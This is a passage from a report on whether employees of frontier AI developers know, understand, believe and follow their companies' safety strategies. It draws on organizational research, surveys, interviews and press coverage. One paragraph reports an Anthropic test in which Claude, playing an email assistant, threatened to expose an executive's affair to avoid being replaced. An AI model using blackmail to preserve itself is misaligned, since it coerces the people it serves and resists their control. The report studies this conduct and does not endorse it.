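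Decoupling can also end without anyone planning it. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-Communist country that had adopted a formal budgeting policy while its officials went on allocating money much as before. To appear to comply, the agency hired staff who could operate the new system. These staff believed in the policy, and as they gained influence, the agency began to follow it. An AI developer that published a safety framework mainly to satisfy governments might likewise end up following it if it hired people who took the framework seriously and they stayed long enough to gain authority.

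### Safety climate in hazardous industries

Researchers studying factories and hospitals have asked about safety more directly. They measure safety climate, which is employees' shared perception of how much their organization actually values safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as speed. Dov Zohar introduced the concept in a 1980 study of Israeli factories. It is similar to the rewarded values that Kennedy and colleagues asked Forest Service managers about.

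Managers tend to see a better climate than their workers do. Sara Singer and colleagues surveyed staff at 15 California hospitals for *The Culture of Safety* (2003) and found that, on average, 18% of answers suggested a weak safety culture. Frontline workers gave more of these answers than senior managers, and nurses gave especially many. Sull's team found the same pattern in business strategy. When everyone below the top team rated their company as average on having priorities that support its strategy, the typical top team put it at the 67th percentile. An AI developer's leaders are probably too optimistic about their own company as well, and a survey that reports only an overall average would not show the gap between their answers and their staff's.

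A 2009 meta-analysis by Michael Christian and colleagues, which pooled the results of many studies, found that these perceptions are related to accidents. Of the factors it examined, the climate shared within a work group had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. Workers' knowledge of safety was closely related to whether they behaved safely, which is a reason to care about the knowledge gap in particular.

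The direction of cause is less clear. In the meta-analysis *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010) found that past injuries predicted safety climate better than safety climate predicted later injuries. People who have just seen a colleague hurt naturally conclude that management doesn't care enough. The researchers also found that perceived management commitment to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries of all the dimensions of climate. So a bad score partly reflects past injuries, but it also helps somewhat in predicting later ones.

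### Does agreement improve results?

Most research on strategic consensus, meaning managers' agreement about strategy, assumes that companies do better when managers agree, but individual studies conflict. Bragaw and Misangyi (2020) list six that found a positive relationship between consensus and company performance, one that found a negative relationship and four that found none. *To agree or not to agree?* (Kellermanns, Walter and colleagues, 2011) pooled the available studies and found that consensus had a positive effect on average, though its strength depended on several other factors.

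Walter, Kellermanns and colleagues (2013), whose team included three of the same researchers, noted two years later in *Strategic alignment* that the meta-analysis behind that average had left a large amount of variation between studies unexplained. Much of it may come from researchers measuring different things under one name. Kellermanns, Walter and colleagues (2005), in *The lack of consensus in strategic consensus research*, had already argued that a study needs to define who is supposed to agree, and about what, in a way that suits its setting. For example, agreement among five executives about entering a new market is quite different from agreement between executives and engineers about when to stop a machine.

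As with injuries and safety climate, the causation could be reversed, because managers can easily agree on a strategy that is making money. An older idea in management research is that disagreement leads to better decisions, but according to *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), four decades of studies had not produced consistent findings on that either. The evidence modestly supports the view that a company gains when its managers agree, but it provides almost no information about whether they have agreed on the right strategy, which was Kaufman's worry about the Forest Service.

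### What carries over to AI developers

Self-reports are almost certainly unreliable at AI developers too, because working on AI doesn't make people better at judging what they know. If 90% of a developer's staff said they understood its safety strategy, that would be little evidence of how many could state it. Generex's chief executive had no reason to doubt the 97% figure until a recall test of her leaders showed it was misleading.

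The percentages don't transfer to AI developers, partly because Sull tested managers and most of the people who train and test AI models don't manage anyone. A safety framework is also longer and has more conditions than a list of company priorities, and it can change more often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in under five months, while Generex's priorities did not change for two years. These differences should lower scores. But many people join AI developers because they care about the mission, and journalists and critics discuss these companies' strategies constantly. Staff might therefore do much better than Sull's managers on why their company builds AI and still do worse on what its framework requires.

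The findings of Crilly and colleagues suggest that the AI developers to worry about are those whose executives don't expect to benefit from safety. Outsiders can rarely check what a developer does about safety, and the firms that decoupled deliberately were also hard to observe. So was the food company, yet it carried out its policy because its executives expected to benefit. Amodei's Race to the Top relies on the same motive, since customers and recruits are supposed to reward careful developers. If they don't, safety becomes mainly a cost that reduces some risks, which is how executives at the deliberate decouplers saw social responsibility. The study covered 17 companies in other industries nearly two decades ago, so its findings are only a hint about how AI developers will behave.

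Safety-climate research is the hardest to transfer to AI developers, because it depends on counting accidents. Factories and hospitals have enough injuries to show whether a survey predicts them. AI developers can't check a staff survey against catastrophes that haven't happened. They could check it against smaller failures, such as alarms nobody answered in time or tests a team skipped before a launch, but an organization with a good record on small failures can still be in serious danger. When the Deepwater Horizon oil rig's well blew out on the evening of April 20, 2010, killing eleven people, company executives were visiting the rig, in part to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day of work.

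## Surveys of people who build AI

No public survey appears to have asked staff at a frontier developer to state their employer's safety strategy, the way Sull's team asked managers to list their companies' priorities. Researchers and campaigners have asked people who build AI about other things, such as how much they worry about it, how fast it should advance and whether they would risk raising a concern. Their answers are some evidence about the belief gap. They also bear on organizational silence, in which employees widely withhold concerns because they expect speaking up to be useless or harmful to them. But many respondents work at universities, so they have no developer's strategy to know.

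### Researchers across the field

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey from the fall of 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The survey was emailed to 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of it. Of these, 68% thought that AI safety, broadly defined, deserved a higher priority than it was getting.

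The team also asked what respondents would do if their own organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and a quarter said they would speak out in the media or online. People risk nothing by threatening to resign on a questionnaire, so these figures probably measure disapproval better than they predict behavior. No safety frameworks existed in 2019, so respondents had none to know about or doubt.

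A later GovAI survey came closer to the content of official strategies. The researchers invited 92 experts from academia, civil society and "AGI labs", a term that covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, according to GovAI's *New Survey*. The 51 who replied rated 50 statements about what such companies should do, and on average they agreed with every one. For example, 98% agreed that the companies should assess risks before deploying a model and let third parties audit it. This shows very little about any of the four gaps, because an employee can think audits are a good idea without knowing whether their employer has promised any.

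Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about knowledge of ideas, but not of policies. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated their familiarity with several concepts on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

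The paper's abstract makes this sound worse by stating that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That seems to be the share who knew it well or fairly well, and at least 37% must have known a little about it. Even the correct figures rely on people grading their own knowledge, and Generex's leaders graded theirs very inaccurately.

Field also found that respondents who knew least about safety concepts worried least about catastrophe, and concluded that better explanations would help. Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

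Only 18 of Field's respondents worked in industry, and only ten were safety researchers, most of them recruited through one fellowship program. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry respondents averaged 3.57 on the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, against 1.57 for the safety researchers. But on whether safety work often slows progress and wastes time, industry respondents averaged 1.86, slightly lower than the safety researchers' 2.14. Perhaps the industry respondents had different work in mind, such as making a product reliable. If so, this is a meaning gap, and a question about support for "safety work" would not reveal it. With so few respondents, the pattern could also be due to chance.

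Whether a question is open or closed matters as much as its wording. In Field's survey, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported on a survey in which researchers described their concerns in their own words. Among 3,718 answers, the most frequent topic was malicious use by criminals or members of the public, at 10.6%, and most respondents were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. The two results are compatible because someone can agree that a danger deserves concern without thinking of it unprompted. An AI developer would likewise get a much higher number if it asked its staff whether they worried about catastrophic misalignment than if it asked them what they worried about.

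Some evidence suggests that AI researchers also disagree about speed. In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favor. However, a university researcher can favor slower development without disagreeing with an employer about it.

### Anonymous answers from inside the developers

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit based in Berlin, has surveyed staff at AI developers. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. AIWI had sent a separate anonymous link for each company to people it could reach through its network, and later added an open call.

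In Koch's survey, 55% of respondents worked at companies that say they have a whistleblowing policy but did not know that it existed. The vast majority had received no training on it, and some could not tell whether they were allowed to take a concern to their company's board. The companies themselves were also asked about their policies, in the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). OpenAI linked to a public policy, while xAI and Anthropic answered that they had policies but had not published them.

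This 55% is probably the most direct public measurement of a knowledge gap at frontier developers. The share of staff unaware of their company's safety framework may be lower, because a framework affects launches and training runs and gets plenty of press coverage, whereas most people have no reason to look for a whistleblowing policy until something goes wrong. On the other hand, knowing that a policy exists is an easy test, and staff who didn't know that could hardly have described what the policy says.

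Embarrassment or fear may keep employees from closing this gap. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a page for its campaign to get the policies published, quotes an employee who felt poorly informed about the company's procedures and added that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Employees can ordinarily fill a gap in their knowledge by asking a colleague, but they may not do so here if asking suggests that they have something to report.

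Roughly half of the respondents also had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks. None had much confidence that the government would understand their concerns or act on them. A unanimous result is stronger evidence when it comes from more people. If one in ten insiders trusted the government, a random group of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), and a random group of 50 would include none about 0.5% of the time.

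AIWI's respondents were not a random sample, and the bias could go either way. People in a whistleblowing charity's network have presumably thought about whistleblowing more than their colleagues have, so the 55% may be too low for staff in general. But employees who know their company's channels and are happy with them have little reason to take such a survey, which would make the figure too high.

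AIWI has since designed a fuller survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and questions. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and has a five-minute core and a ten-minute extension. The questions cover concerns that staff could raise, barriers to raising them, how companies evaluate them and where staff can take them, but not the employer's safety strategy. AIWI promises a report, but no results from this version seem to be public yet.

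Anonymity makes it hard to check that respondents work where they say they do. AIWI sends links through particular recruitment routes, asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and removes contradictory responses. It also uses what it calls metadata on completion to look for odd patterns in how people move through the survey, although the same page promises "no metadata collection". AIWI may only mean metadata that could identify someone, but a nervous employee who reads both statements might well decide not to respond.

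All the questions are optional, including the one about where the respondent works, and AIWI does not plan to compare companies. This is sensible if the aim is to get frightened people to answer, but it means the report may not show whether staff at xAI, for example, know less about their channels than staff at Anthropic.

### Silence in meetings

In October, Mousicos (2026) reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking seemed professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting (the process by which employees gradually gain ownership of promised shares).

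If the second reason is common at frontier developers, it supports the prediction that equity pay makes a belief gap harder to detect, because these employees kept a doubt to themselves to protect their shares. The survey may also show a belief gap about speed, since 72% said they would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capabilities. Amodei calls a pause undesirable, so an Anthropic employee who gave that answer would disagree with the chief executive on a central point.

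But the 82% figure warrants caution. The question covered any "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern, so an engineer who once let an exaggerated slide pass counts the same as one who hid evidence of a dangerous model. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the staff of a few frontier developers. And a marketing agency, like Sull's consulting firm, has a commercial interest in a striking number.

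The most important facts about a survey of people who build AI are how many people the surveyors invited, how they found them and how many replied. With these facts, a reader can work out how wrong the results might be.

### A bound on selection bias

Selection bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Suppose, for illustration, that Movchan invited 1,000 workers and 100 replied. Then 82 of them reported staying silent, and the true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from about 8% (82 in 1,000), if none of the other 900 had ever stayed silent, to about 98% (982 in 1,000), if all of them had.

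In general, if a share *r* of staff respond and a share *p* of those say yes, then the true share lies between

*rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*).

The lower limit counts every nonrespondent as a no, and the upper limit counts them all as yes. The distance between the limits is 1 − *r*, which depends only on the response rate, so surveying more people doesn't narrow it if the same fraction reply. With *p* at 82%, at least 61% of the people invited would have to respond to prove that a majority had stayed silent.

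The same arithmetic works for the surveys with known response rates:

| Survey and statement | Response rate | Respondents who agreed | Possible share of everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: AI safety should have a higher priority | 17% | 68% | 12–94% |
| Field: researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 10% | 78% | 8–98% |
| GovAI: companies should assess risks before deployment | 55% | 98% | 54–99% |

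Only the GovAI survey shows a majority regardless of how non-respondents would have answered, and only among the 92 experts its researchers invited. The bound accounts for people who ignored the invitation, but not for a badly chosen list of invitees or dishonest answers. It can't be calculated for a survey with an open link, like AIWI's public call, because nobody knows how many people saw the link and didn't respond.

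The limits are extreme cases, and the true figure is usually well inside them, but moderate selection can still distort the result a lot. Suppose that 600 of Movchan's imaginary 1,000 workers had stayed silent, and that 12% of those replied, compared with 4% of the rest. Of the 88 replies, 72 (82%) would come from people who had stayed silent. The headline figure could therefore be 22 points too high if interest in the subject made those people three times as likely to reply. It could also be too low, since a worker who is afraid of being blacklisted may not want to disclose it on a stranger's web form.

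Sometimes the direction of the bias is clear. METR (2026) had found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down by 20%, and it began a follow-up experiment in August 2025. This time, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR concluded that its new data were unreliable and probably understated how much AI helped, presumably because the developers who gained most from it were the most likely to refuse. METR could infer this because the developers explained why they refused, but people who ignore a survey about speaking up rarely give a reason.

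Nonresponse can bias a survey even when the response rate is fairly good. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* describes a two-question survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Forty-four (38%) replied, and the write-up warns that people's views may have affected whether they responded. These were specialists answering questions about their own subject, so an outsider surveying busy engineers about their employer should probably expect a lower rate.

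### When the employer asks

A developer has a complete list of its staff, so it can at least see who didn't answer a survey. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that xAI's framework was the only one to mention employee surveys. The company says it will ask employees for their "views and projections of important future developments in AI", such as gains in capability and benchmark results. The answers might help xAI prepare for its next model, but they wouldn't show whether the employees had read the framework. Developers also use staff surveys as evidence in their risk assessments, with questions about what the models can do.

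Another survey by METR (2026) suggests that such judgments can depend on what people have read. Technical workers estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiple of 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff reported the smallest change of any group studied. METR suspects that they remembered earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Similarly, if a developer told its staff that most of their colleagues had failed a recall test on its strategy, fewer would probably claim to understand the strategy, even though their understanding had not changed.

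AIWI wants developers to publish evidence, such as anonymous survey results, that their staff know, understand and trust the whistleblowing system. It found that none of the major companies publishes any measure of how well its system works.

Employees who fear for their shares may not be frank in a survey run by the company that issues them. A developer could get around this by giving its staff list to an outside pollster who never passes on individual answers. The pollster could pick a few hundred people at random and pay them properly for their time, instead of emailing everyone and relying on volunteers. If 300 were invited, 240 replied and 82% of those reported staying silent, the share among all 300 would be between 66% and 86%, depending on how the other 60 would have answered. Sampling error would add about five points either way. The pollster could also ask participants to write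 down, from memory, what the company has promised to do when a model reaches one of its capability thresholds.

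## Interviews and fieldwork with AI practitioners

Interviews should be better than surveys at finding meaning gaps and conduct gaps, because an interviewer can ask what someone means by a word, or what happened the last time a rule got in the way of a launch. Researchers have interviewed many people in the AI industry, but mostly about responsible AI, a broad label for work to make AI systems fair, explainable, private and safe. Only one academic study reports how many of its interviewees worked at frontier developers (seven).

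### Awareness without training

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the papers with an average of 27 participants. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks questions as they go. So this literature mostly records what practitioners say they do, which Argyris and Schön would call their espoused theory.

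Practitioners have become more aware of AI ethics. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their jobs until a researcher asked, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In later studies, even staff with no responsible-AI duties were better able to explain why fairness and explainability matter. Most comparisons over time involve different people, but Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a general shift toward taking AI ethics seriously. Some practitioners in other studies said they first realized the subject was important when their employer introduced a policy on it. This is modest evidence that an internal policy can narrow the knowledge gap, at least by making staff aware that the policy exists.

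More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners, including people whose job is responsible AI, lack expertise or training. In one 2022 study, participants tried to make a model less biased by removing the information about people's sex. This often fails because other information, such as occupation, partly reveals their sex. Someone who does this at work may know the company's fairness policy, agree with it, and sincerely believe they have complied, but the company still isn't following it and nobody notices. A frontier developer would have the same problem if an evaluator ran a required test with badly written prompts and concluded that a dangerous model was harmless.

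More than 120 papers also mention that companies prioritize other AI development over responsible AI. Responsible AI teams are understaffed and have to fit their evaluations into product teams' schedules. Managers push back when the work costs money or would delay a launch. Some practitioners worry that their work will become box-checking.

Company policies have become more serious, according to Deng and colleagues. Early papers described corporate principles decoupled from technical teams' daily work, whereas recent ones describe mandatory checklists, internal audits and oversight boards. But practitioners in studies from 2024 and 2025 had trouble turning their companies' policies into steps they could follow. If companies now carry out policies that are too general to change much, means–ends decoupling may be replacing policy–practice decoupling, as Bromley and Powell would expect.

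The counts show how many papers mention a problem, not how many practitioners have it, and researchers who ask about obstacles will naturally hear about them. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well but are not outsiders.

### Responsibility without authority

In an older study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019 and found weak support for staff who take on this work. Fourteen worked on their responsible-AI projects alone, and eleven did the work on top of their official jobs. Many reported that the subject could be taboo. One said that when someone raised a new kind of problem, people tended to ask, "Whose job is this?" Volunteers struggled to get credit in performance reviews, and some put their careers at risk.

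Most of these people had to rely on persuasion. One collected screenshots of a system's bad outputs and sent them to influential colleagues. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to launch. Rakova and colleagues also found that individual and team incentives often conflicted with the organization's mission statement. Forest Service managers had reported much the same thing about the values their agency rewarded.

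*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2023 study in which Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people who were trying to establish AI ethics inside technology companies. The interviewees' teams were unstable, practice had become disconnected from principle, and ethical concerns were a low priority.

Both studies sampled people who were already trying to change their companies and who are probably more frustrated than their colleagues. They are also more likely to notice a conduct gap because they repeatedly encounter it.

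Frontier developers have since given some staff more formal authority. Under OpenAI's pause rule, for example, the teams that get an alert don't have to persuade a product manager first. After a workshop at a machine-learning conference, Rakova and colleagues similarly recommended that people at several levels of an organization be able to veto a project. An interviewer at OpenAI could ask whether anyone has used the pause rule against a manager's wishes and, if so, how that person's next performance review went.

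### What software engineers mean by "AI safety"

Gao and colleagues interviewed downstream developers, who build software on top of AI models trained by others. They contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, a website where people share such models, and 13 attended an interview. The team recruited five more people from its own contacts, then discarded two unhelpful interviews, which left 16.

Early in each interview, the researchers asked what the participant thought about "AI safety", without defining it. One participant talked about making sure that a model's answers did not break local laws or offend anyone. Another listed jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), stolen data, bugs in AI-written code, racist outputs and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). A third mentioned privacy and hallucinations, and said these were the main focus of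 their work. According to the researchers, participants consistently took the question to be about local engineering failures like these.

Frontier developers' official strategies are mostly about much larger dangers, such as biological weapons and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The contrast is the clearest evidence of a meaning gap in any of these interviews, but it has two weaknesses. The participants did not work for a frontier developer, so the study shows that the word's meaning varies between occupations and only suggests that it varies inside one company. The interviewers also steered the discussion back to technical failures when somebody brought up superintelligence replacing humans, so at least some participants probably had the larger dangers in mind too. The answers to the opening question are better evidence than the rest of the interviews because they came before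 most of the steering.

An open question about the word "safety" worked here because these developers had no official definition to repeat. An engineer at Anthropic might well recite the company's definition and then go back to fixing hallucinations, so a better question there would be "What was the last safety problem you worked on?" Product engineers at frontier developers do similar work to Gao and colleagues' participants and would probably give similar answers. If an executive asked such a team whether it had dealt with its safety problems, the team could honestly say yes without having considered anything in the safety framework.

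### Disagreement among safety specialists

People who specialize in AI safety are more likely to use the word "safety" as the official strategies do, but they disagree about the strategies. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be broadly like the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Seven more or less accepted the scenario in which a misaligned AI system takes over the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Three thought that campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, and one favored a pause.

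Five interviewees thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although concern about safety had helped to motivate the founding of each. One of them, Daniel Filan, asked what people would think if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people who were very worried about climate change. This view contradicts the central premise of Anthropic's strategy, that careful developers should be at the frontier. Another interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, thought that OpenAI might have done more good than harm because ChatGPT gave the world some experience with AI. OpenAI makes a similar argument for iterative deployment.

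McLean did not raise every topic with everyone, so five is a minimum. He also chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which makes the group look more divided than the field is. Still, a developer that hires safety researchers from this community will hire some people who already disagree. If 30% of Anthropic's safety researchers doubted the Race to the Top, they might have had those doubts before they joined, so the figure would not necessarily mean that the company had explained the strategy badly or that they had become disillusioned.

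Ahmed and colleagues (2024) observed online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions for an ethnography that gives a different impression of the same community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that they found tight networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and that they saw a risk of monoculture, in which everyone comes to think alike.

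Both accounts could be right, because a community can look uniform on its forums but divided when someone asks its members individually, much like the engineers at Kunda's Tech. McLean asked people to set others' opinions aside, and four of them complained that many in the field defer to a few prominent thinkers.

### Researchers at frontier developers

No academic seems to have published an ethnography from inside a frontier developer. Secrecy is an obvious reason, but AI safety researchers also rarely study people. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that about 1% studied people, while 94% relied on automated metrics.

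The closest substitute is a set of interviews from August and September 2025. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 about AI systems that do AI research, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, a category that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, and four used to work at one.

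All seven current employees said the subject was discussed regularly at work. One was impressed that "the leaders are aware of these worries and talk openly about them", and that they encouraged staff to think about them too. Academics, by contrast, felt they had to be careful. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised such ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

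This openness doesn't necessarily contradict the silence that Movchan's survey found among AI workers. An employee can talk freely about superintelligence in general and still say nothing about a test her own team skipped, which is much riskier to mention. Participants at the companies also pointed out that firm believers tend to leave academia for frontier developers. If so, the openness partly results from hiring people who already share the leaders' worries, and it may not extend to people who think those worries are silly or to those who think the company is making them worse.

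The interviews covered two ideas that official strategies depend on, though they did not test knowledge of any company's policy. One is iterative deployment, which assumes that the public gets to see each new generation of AI. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, only a fifth expected companies to publicly release models that can do AI research, while half expected companies to keep them for internal use. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 out of 25, which doesn't match its results section.) Most of those who expected secrecy presumably had competition in mind, since 12 participants mentioned that a company would not want to give rivals such a useful tool. Iterative deployment is part of OpenAI's strategy, so an OpenAI employee who expects secrecy is predicting that the company will abandon that part when it matters most.

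Participants were also divided over red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A forecaster at a nonprofit argued that the more concretely somebody defines a red line, the less it has to do with the danger itself. A benchmark score is easy to check, for example, but a model might reach the score and be harmless, or be dangerous without reaching it. Frontier safety frameworks have the same difficulty because they are built around capability thresholds. A researcher at a frontier company thought that any limit fixed today would look "pretty silly" later. That could be a belief gap about the main device in the official strategy, but the researcher was worried about banning future progress and might not object to thresholds that a company can revise as it learns more.

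Field and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort participants into the categories in their charts, although some participants worked at Anthropic. One author did the rest of the coding alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same themes. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, and one of the paper's authors, David Krueger, had been among McLean's interviewees. The two studies are therefore less independent than they look. The paper does not break down the seven employees by company, which protects them but prevents readers from comparing what they said with their own employer's strategy.

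### Reporting with the company's permission

Journalists have spent more time inside frontier developers than academics have, on terms set by the companies. In *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article about Anthropic, Lewis-Kraus writes that outsiders could visit only two of the company's ten floors and that someone escorted him even to the bathroom. In a radio interview for Fresh Air, *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026), he described what staff had told him and called his public relations minders "gracious and gentle and firm."

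He said that almost everyone at Anthropic felt the company and the industry were moving too quickly, and wished something would solve the collective action problem so that everyone could slow down. Some told him openly that AI development should slow down or perhaps even stop, and that it would be nice if something outside the company forced this. Others thought that if Anthropic didn't build AI carefully, it would leave the field to competitors who mostly wanted power. He noticed little conflict between colleagues and called the company "very mission-aligned".

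Much of this restates the official strategy. The only people who clearly disagree with Amodei are those who would like AI development to stop, and the Fresh Air interview does not indicate how many there were. Staff seem to know the company's reasons for building AI, which fits the prediction that people who join for the mission can explain it well.

The program appeared on February 18, 2026, six days before Anthropic dropped its promise to halt if its safeguards fell behind its models. So the employees who hoped for an outside force were working under a policy that still committed Anthropic to stop by itself in some circumstances. They may not have known about the promise, which would be a knowledge gap, or they may have doubted that the company would keep it, which would be a belief gap. They may also have thought, correctly, that the promise did not apply, because a company can have adequate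 safeguards for its current models and still be moving too fast. In that case there was no gap. A reporter could have distinguished between these explanations by asking the employees what the policy would require Anthropic to do if a safeguard was late.

Anthropic's staff had been just as frank about their fears in 2023, when Kevin Roose spent weeks at the company's headquarters, at its invitation, for a New York Times article, *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*. He sat in on product meetings and expected to hear about a bright future, but employees kept telling him about the harms that later systems might cause. Anthropic cites the danger of AI as part of its reason for existing, so an employee who tells a reporter that the product might be catastrophic is agreeing with the leadership, not dissenting as they would be at most companies. Fear of AI is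 therefore a poor measure of the belief gap at Anthropic, and doubts about whether the company's presence at the frontier helps would be a better one.

One remark to Lewis-Kraus suggests that staff may also understand safety tests in different ways. In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude play an email assistant at a fictional company. Claude learned that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. According to a quotation published by Willison (2026), a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team said that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" that would make the risk feel real. The same test can also serve the company's framework, but staff who want a memorable story will look for the most alarming thing a model can do, while those estimating a risk also need to know how often it happens. One person's comment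 can't show how many colleagues share this view.

The company's permission affects some of this evidence more than the rest. When an employee says in front of a press officer that AI development should perhaps stop, the statement is fairly credible, because the employee had good reason to say something milder. It also suggests that Anthropic tolerates that opinion. But readers learn almost nothing when nobody mentions a skipped test or a broken commitment, since few people would bring one up with a press officer present.

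Employees whom researchers contact directly can speak without a minder present, but they are still bound by confidentiality agreements. McLean's interviewees noted that contracts limit what safety researchers may say about their employers, sometimes for life. Even at the ordinary companies that Rakova and colleagues studied, where the interviews were mostly about bias, the researchers recorded only 11 of the 26 interviews, and several people asked to check the notes for identifying details. Under these conditions, an employee can give a general opinion of the safety strategy. But to show that the company had departed from it, they would usually have to describe test results, dates and internal decisions that they have agreed to keep secret.

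## Public statements by employees: the pacing petition and the resignations

Some employees speak up without researchers having to find them and persuade them to talk. During 2026, more than a thousand signed a petition about the pace of AI development, and several people resigned and publicly explained why. They chose what to say and when, so their statements show what some insiders most wanted outsiders to hear, but are a poor guide to the opinions of those who kept quiet.

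### What the petition asks

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of several frontier developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints it in full. The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They argue that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. They therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for a joint slowdown.

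The signatories do not ask any company to slow down now, or say what should trigger a slowdown or how long it should last. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and signed the petition, put it more strongly in September, writing that many employees "desperately want to slow down" so that there is time to find safer ways of building AI, and that the petition was meant to express this. Both men could be right, because slowing down is not the same as pausing, but we can't tell from a signature which of the two a signatory wants.

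The drafters seem to have left such questions open on purpose. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that the public would take it to mean models that break out of test environments, while signatories would be thinking of machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate but defends it because blunter wording would have attracted fewer signatures. The ambiguity probably made it a better petition, but it also made the signatures harder to interpret.

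Signing was not an act of dissent either, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both endorsed the petition within about a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Amodei signed it, as did at least four other Anthropic co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Its main argument, that no company can realistically slow down alone, is also the reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping its promise to halt, so an Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the official strategy. A signature from Google or Meta may show more independence, since Mowshowitz mentions no endorsement from either company.

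The petition also contains no promise that a company could break. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that on August 28, a month after the petition appeared, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra. An OpenAI employee who had signed might well have been dismayed. But OpenAI had only endorsed building tools for a future slowdown, so starting a new model was not, by itself, a conduct gap.

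### How many signed

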